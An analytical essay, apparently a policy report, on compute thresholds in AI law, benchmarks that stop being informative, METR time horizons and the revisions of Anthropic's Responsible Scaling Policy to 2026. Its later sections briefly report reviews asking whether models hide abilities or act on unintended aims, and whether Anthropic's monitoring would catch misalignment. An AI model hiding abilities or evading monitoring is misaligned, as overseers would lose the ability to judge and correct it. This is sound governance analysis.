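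Outsiders cannot count these models precisely, because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to estimate it from a model's test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. For example, it puts Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25, but if that estimate is too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 0.7 × 10^25, which is below the EU's limit. The method is also slightly circular, because legislators chose compute as a stand-in for ability and outsiders then infer compute from ability. A regulator that can demand the developer's records does not have this problem.

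### The same ability for less compute

A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as developers learn to train models more efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. SB 53 would not apply to a developer that trained such a model unless it had also trained one above the threshold.

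The figure of three is rounded from the result of a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reviews the available estimates, reports that the study found the required compute halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

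| Assumed rate | Compute needed after two years to match 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Three times a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Halving every 8.4 months (central estimate) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| Halving every 4.5 months | 2.5 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Halving every 14.3 months | 3.1 × 10^25 | 48 months |

On the central estimate, by October 2026, three years after Biden's order, a developer could use only 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's limit, to match a model built with 10^26 operations and the methods of 2023.

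A steady yearly rate may be misleading, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates the total gain over about a decade at roughly 3,360 times, compared with 22,000 in the study by Ho and colleagues. That averages about 2.3 times a year, but most of the gain came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains were also much larger for big training runs than for small ones. A compute limit might therefore work fairly well for several years and then become much less effective when somebody finds a better design. Developers also increasingly use AI in their own research, which could speed up the search for one.

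Distillation also weakens the link between compute and risk. A developer has a large model write many worked answers, then trains a smaller model on them. To use invented numbers, a company might use 3 × 10^26 operations to train the large model and 5 × 10^24 to train the small one. The small model would learn much of the large model's skill in the subjects the answers cover. SB 53 would still apply to this company because of its large model, but it might not apply to a second company that collected the answers through a public chatbot and had never trained a large model. The recitals of the AI Act count the computation used to generate synthetic data, but that is a small part of the computation that went into creating the skill.

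Users can also improve a trained model's results by using more computation when it answers, for example by letting it reason for longer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This computation does not count toward the training total, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still match a larger one if a user pays for a long run.

### Whether to lower the limit or raise it

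To keep covering models of the same ability, a legislature would have to divide its compute limit by about 2.7 every year. To cover only the leading models, it would have to multiply the limit by 4.6 every year, because that is how fast the compute of the largest training runs has been growing, according to Epoch AI. After two years, a limit of 10^26 would fall to 1.4 × 10^25 under the first approach and rise to 2.1 × 10^27 under the second, which is about 150 times as high.

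The AI Act doesn't settle which approach is right. When the Commission adjusts the compute threshold, it has to consider both algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it, and the state of the art, which is a reason to raise it.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the risk. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after other models overtake it, so the threshold should fall. If the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise. A falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies. SB 53 deals with this problem partly through its revenue test, but that test also lets a small company with a dangerous model avoid the heaviest duties.

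### Compute as a first filter

A good argument for compute limits is that a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before the run starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Counting operations also takes little effort, and the result doesn't depend on an examiner's choice of questions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* says compute is most useful as an initial metric for picking out models that need closer evaluation, although it notes that methods of counting operations are still unclear for some types of system.

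A compute threshold works well when passing it triggers a light duty, such as notifying a regulator, and closer examination determines any further duties. SB 53 relies on the threshold more heavily, because a developer that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under the law, whatever its models can do.

One alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for algorithmic efficiency. It addresses the right problem, but a regulator would need a reliable estimate of that efficiency, and the best current estimate of how long the compute needed for a given performance takes to halve has an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

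*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give numerical limits. These four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of 1,000. One adds a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of a finished base model. This would cover a company that makes an existing model much more capable without training a new one from scratch. Two would also limit the processing speed of computing facilities, which inspectors could check from the hardware without knowing what anyone was training.

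### How a test stops being informative

Capability tests measure what a model can do, which compute only approximates. A low score can be strong evidence of safety. If a model fails easy questions about laboratory work after its developer has seriously tried to elicit its best performance, it probably cannot guide a novice through difficult work. A high score is harder to interpret because real work may involve much that the questions leave out. Once every new model scores high, the test can no longer provide evidence that any of them is safe, and it does not show how dangerous they are.

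SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen to a widely used test. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real software problems, selected from 1,699 candidates that experts had reviewed. The model receives a description of a fault and must repair the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI used the benchmark to track progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework.

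Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

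About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 83.6 per cent, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately reach. If a safety framework had set its capability threshold at 90 per cent, no model could have legitimately crossed it, however capable.

OpenAI also found errors that could inflate scores. The problems come from public code, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them recalled a required parameter from the software's release notes. A score on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be too low or too high, and an outsider could not tell which. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the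 benchmark flawed.

Biology tests have become outdated in a similar way. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic and xAI have used, consists of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent when the test came out in April 2025, so it would already have exceeded a cut-off set at the expert average.

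A developer can then replace the questions with a trial in which novices plan or carry out harmless versions of the work, some with the model's help and some without. A trial is closer to the real risk but takes longer and costs more. Its result may still be ambiguous. In 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons.

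### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability on a scale without a maximum score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI agent on each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the agent's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time.

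An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR still needs harder tasks to measure the latest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that its newly enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that these models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's February estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

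METR published an update in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. Some of the new tasks require judgement and have no answer that a computer can check. In one, the models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks should stay informative for longer, but a qualified person has to assess each result.

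### From doubling times to review intervals

The doubling time is a rough guide to how often developers and regulators should review their tests. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6) over *t* months. The last column applies this growth to the current task length of 27 hours.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length | Task length at the next review |
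|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 272 hours |
| 24 months | 102 times | About 2,700 hours |

This calculation simply extends a trend and is not a forecast. Over ISO's five-year review period the factor would be about 100,000, but that is too long a period to extrapolate the trend.

To remain useful between the yearly reviews that the EU Code of Practice and the state laws require, a test of this kind would need tasks about ten times as long as those the best model now completes in half its attempts. Each task would take 272 hours, or 34 working days, and METR would have to pay skilled people to work on it for that long to measure its difficulty. With reviews every six months, tasks of 11 working days would be enough. When Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews, it accepted that between reviews the length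 of tasks models can complete would grow about tenfold instead of threefold.

Progress also comes in jumps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about 12. A review after each major release would catch a jump like that, which a calendar-based review could miss.

### How far to trust the trend

The trend is more reliable than the measurement of any single model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. But a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wider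 still, spanning about 13 months of growth at the current rate. It would therefore be unwise to make a serious consequence depend on whether one model's horizon exceeds, say, 20 hours.

The trend depends more on the period it covers than on these statistical choices. In January, METR put the doubling time at 197 days for models since 2019 and 131 days for those since 2023. Growth would be 3.6 times a year at the first rate and 6.9 times at the second.

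Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship is more regular for longer tasks, so this objection weakens the early part of METR's trend more than it weakens calculations about current models.

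A stronger objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

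How useful time horizons are for deciding how often to review a test depends on the risk being tested. An attacker's software either breaks into a system or does not, so hacking resembles the tasks on which models have improved fastest, and a yearly review of hacking tests is probably too slow. Growing a pathogen involves physical work and slow, unclear feedback, so time horizons are a much weaker guide to how often a biology test needs review.

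### What could replace ageing tests

The case for automated tests is much the same as the case for compute limits. Once METR has built its tasks, it can evaluate a new model in one to two weeks, and a developer can run such tests before release. A cheap test can also identify the weaker models, so that developers run expensive trials only on the models that need them. This works only while some models still fail the test, so a developer has to keep adding harder questions.

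OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro for now, which it found to be less contaminated. For the longer term, it favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. Private tasks are much less likely to end up in training data, and a human grader can accept a correct solution that an automatic test would reject. But when a private test supports a safety claim, the public can't inspect the problems and report faulty ones, as it could with SWE-bench Verified. It has to trust whoever holds the test that the questions are sound and have not become easier.

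## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic had to deal with outdated tests sooner than most developers, because it was the first to publish a safety framework that depended on testing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy appeared in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy eight times.

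### The design of September 2023

Anthropic wrote the policy for risks that did not exist yet. In 2023 nobody knew when a model would be able to help somebody make a biological weapon, so the company used if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, it would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights, according to the announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Other developers and several legislatures later copied this approach in some form.

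The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's models of 2023 needed only ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 called for stronger barriers to misuse and better protection of the model weights. Anthropic described both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards such capable models would need.

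The levels constrained Anthropic because it promised to stop if it could not meet them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to hold back a finished model until its safeguards were ready, even while competitors released their own models.

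The promise was supposed to motivate Anthropic's own staff first, since a company that needs a safeguard before it can launch a product has a strong reason to finish the safeguard. Anthropic says this happened with ASL-3. To meet that level, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold. This is Anthropic's own account, but a company that applies burdensome safeguards despite such doubt is acting as an if-then commitment requires.

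### Version 2: looser tests, same promise

Version 1.0 kept technical standards in a document that was hard to change. The board had to approve the tests in advance. The policy also fixed how often to run them, how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and how much safety margin to leave.

The margin was sixfold, so the tests had to trigger a warning by the time a model reached about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic also had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still have only about two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

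Within a year, Anthropic had failed to follow some of these rules exactly. A review from October 2024 on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) lists four lapses. The company finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one subject could not establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

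Version 2.0, published the same month, added that flexibility. It extended the time between rounds of tests from three months to six and replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how fast abilities would grow. Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running prespecified tests.

Anthropic's decision to drop the prespecified tests was reasonable, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and a fixed test can miss a risk that nobody had thought of when it was written. The change to the buffer is less clearly justified. Anthropic argued that the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about the right margin, which is probably true, but that uncertainty is also a reason to keep a large margin.

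The longer interval has a clearer drawback. Anthropic said the three-month rule had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of running them well. But METR found that the length of task a model can complete has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six. The change also made the rule harder for outsiders to check, because anyone can tell whether two rounds of tests were more than three months apart, but "far enough" from a threshold is a matter of judgement.

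Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one. It promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups.

Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the biological threat at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak would cause this more easily than a theft would. It also said that few employees could steal the weights.

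This is weakening in the sense used here, and readers easily miss this kind. Models had not changed in a way that made insiders less dangerous. The argument may be correct, but it would have been just as correct when Anthropic wrote the stricter standard. Anthropic also made the change in May 2025, the month it had to start meeting ASL-3.

The central promise stayed in place through all of these changes. The layering hypothesis fits the policy rather well up to version 2.2, because the tests and controls changed a good deal while the layers above them changed very little.

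### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise itself with Version 3.0, which has two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. The table summarises three of the four thresholds as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

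| A model that can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3-strength safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Safeguards that hold against well-funded groups, probably including security near RAND's level 4 |
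| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security projects, complete logs of critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review | Safeguards that hold against attackers backed by top states, and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

RAND, a research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on five levels, and level 4 is meant to resist serious attempts by states to steal them. For known weapons, Anthropic's own plans and the recommendations are nearly the same, and the company expects to satisfy both. For AI research they differ widely, because Anthropic plans largely projects and reports, while the recommendation requires developers to achieve a result.

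The ASL-3 protections stayed in the policy, and their wording is useful. Anthropic may update the technology and change the details, but its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. A similar minimum standard for the other commitments would have made later versions of the policy much easier to compare with earlier ones.

The rewrite also changed the policy's principle. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what other developers did. It now commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks, and it may argue partly from marginal risk. A model that would have been too dangerous under the old principle could be acceptable under the new one if competitors already offered something equally dangerous. This counts against the layering hypothesis, since the principle was the one part it predicted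 would last.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In the more likely case of a close race with some careless competitors, Anthropic does not promise to delay, but says it would strongly consider it.

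### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. The capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the level of risk unclear. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question either, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

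The higher safety levels might also be impossible for one company to reach alone. RAND had described its level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models approached dangerous abilities, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

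The underlying argument is about collective action. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this had not happened when it changed the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

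Ambiguity in the thresholds is a reason to write better ones, but it does not explain why a company should drop its promise to pause. Anthropic had already handled ambiguity in May 2025 by applying the safeguards anyway. The impossibility of level 5 is a better reason, because a company that promises something it cannot do will either break the promise or reinterpret it, and outsiders are less likely to notice a reinterpretation. However, a promise to pause until safeguards are ready only matters when those safeguards are difficult to achieve.

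So the case rests mostly on collective action. It assumes that Anthropic would be considerably more careful than the companies that would take its place, and that a pause would do little to persuade others to follow. Both assumptions depend on facts that nobody can observe in advance. The first is plausible, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it. The second is doubtful under the company's own "race to the top" theory, in which one developer's good practice leads others to adopt it.

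Anthropic has since asked governments to provide the missing coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines principles for a law on frontier AI. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), these include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This resembles the if-then commitment of 2023, but would bind every developer.

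### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode listed version 3 among the company's failings because it abandons commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including very strong biological safeguards and its support for SB 53.

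Holden Karnofsky, who led much of the work on the rewrite, had defended it in a personal post in February. He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. But he accepted that people had easily come to believe the company had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Both sides can find support in the policy's earlier versions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that reached a mixed verdict on version 3.0, pointed out that earlier versions contained an escape clause. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall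 level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

The promise to pause therefore always had conditions. But the escape clause required a particular event, and outsiders could have asked Anthropic to show that it had happened. Version 3.0 removed the general duty to wait even though no such event had occurred, and listed the narrow situations where a duty to wait would still apply. Judging by what readers had been led to expect, it is fair to call this a broken promise, though Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the text and announced the change openly, before the promise had stopped it from releasing anything.

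The promise was useful to outsiders because it would hold even when it became hard to keep. If a company can withdraw a promise as soon as it expects that difficulty, a competitor or a government has less reason to rely on the next one, even if the company is open about the withdrawal and has good reasons for it.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the old promise mainly with duties to explain itself. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that explains how each serious threat could arise, what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and describe any noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major part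 in a decision to go ahead, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the board.

The policy requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report.

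Anthropic began with voluntary trials. The first results came in May 2026, when METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion without the evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report in response.

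Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from eight claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was harsher than the previous review. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the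 public evidence suggested.

The policy did not require this review, as Anthropic had not concluded in August that any of its models was highly capable. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, though it cut nothing. Letting a critic publish such a verdict is evidence of good faith. But the verdict is awkward for the new design, which depends on the quality of Anthropic's arguments now that a poor argument no longer stops a release.

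Delay is another weakness. METR published its reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, but they cover Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The second review came almost four months after that date, and METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks models can complete doubles in about that time. Four days after the second review, Anthropic issued the documentation for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

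### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap contains goals for safety work that Anthropic expects to be ambitious but achievable. They are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to publish its progress, keep old versions available and try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it.

One goal, which Anthropic set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such workarounds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

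This looks like the kind of pressure on staff that the old policy was supposed to create, but without a pause to enforce it. The goal was specific and had a date, and Anthropic kept the original wording where readers can compare it with the result. However, Anthropic chose the goal, assessed its own work, and had said from the beginning that it was moderately confident of success. It is not yet clear from the Roadmap what the company does when a goal is important but turns out to be unachievable.

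### Defining automated AI research

The threshold for automated AI research matters more than the others because it determines when a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic added it in version 2.0 for systems that could significantly advance AI development, and has rewritten it repeatedly since.

Version 2.1 split the threshold in two. The lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", roughly the combined growth of computing power and efficiency. The higher threshold required at least ASL-4 security, so the promise to pause would have applied if it was met without that security.

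In February 2026, shortly before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Version 3.0 defined dramatic acceleration as AI compressing into one year the progress that would take two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024.

Readers soon noticed that this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI as a whole improves. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, because researchers also need computing power and time to run experiments. Anthropic chose the second meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later.

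In an example the policy now gives, computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Version 3.4, in July, responded to a harder question, which was how to treat AI that speeds up progress while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year and would now have dropped to 5 without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the rate relative to what it would otherwise have been, but this does not cross the threshold under version 3.4. Anthropic must see or expect a rate twice as high as both the rate it would expect without AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the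 doubling must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that constant progress does not qualify. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross than the alternative reading would. The change took effect one week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models.

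The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but the result was very close to that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private version to calculate that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. No method of measuring the speed of research can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

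On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The policy allows this, since Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. Relying on expectations is sensible because a measured trend confirms an acceleration only after the research has taken place. But Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's newsroom or policy pages, and the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected.

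The decision exposes a gap in the drafting. The threshold now concerns a company's rate of progress, but the requirement for external review depends on whether a particular model has crossed it. In its documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic says it does not believe this model has crossed the threshold. The company could therefore argue that the general rule still requires no external review of a report on its current models, although its own plan for what it will do once past the threshold includes such a review.

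The history of this threshold suggests that it needed so many versions because AI's effect on the speed of research is hard to measure. A biology test can measure what a single model can do, but the speed of research also depends on staff, computing power and earlier discoveries, and nobody can rerun the year without AI to see the difference. The threshold's vague wording did no harm while models were far from it, but each step closer produced a case that the wording did not settle.

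### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. This deadline is stricter than the one in SB 53, which allows 30 days after a change. The table lists the revisions since the rewrite.

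| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause in any circumstances |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for AI research; full Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; duty to disclose redactions |

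Version 3.4 still appears to be the latest. Zinner's article of 12 November cites no later version, and the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page at that time was the August Risk Report.

Version 3.2 gave the trust real powers, and the duty to disclose redactions makes Risk Reports easier to judge. But fewer employees now see the full reports, and Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much. The restriction is understandable, because the company had grown and some of the information was highly sensitive.

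The trust can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, including the rule that grants this veto. Directors will probably hesitate to overrule the body that elects most of them, but a formal veto over changes that weaken the policy would be more reliable.

Anthropic documents the smallest changes to its policy best. Its updates page has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. In the changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.4 in five numbered points. For version 3.0, which withdrew the promise to pause, it only calls the policy a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. A list of the old commitments and what became of each would be easier to read than a redline of a complete rewrite, which would be almost unreadable.

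### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

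The policy does not seem to have required the delay. The first promise to delay applies only if Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. After the decision of 10 November, Anthropic could reasonably be said to meet the first condition, but Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor close to having such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not claimed that there is. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and version 3.1 had made clear that the company was free to delay when the policy did not require it.

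Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Supporters of the rewrite can point out that the company acted well without being required to, and at some disadvantage to itself. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

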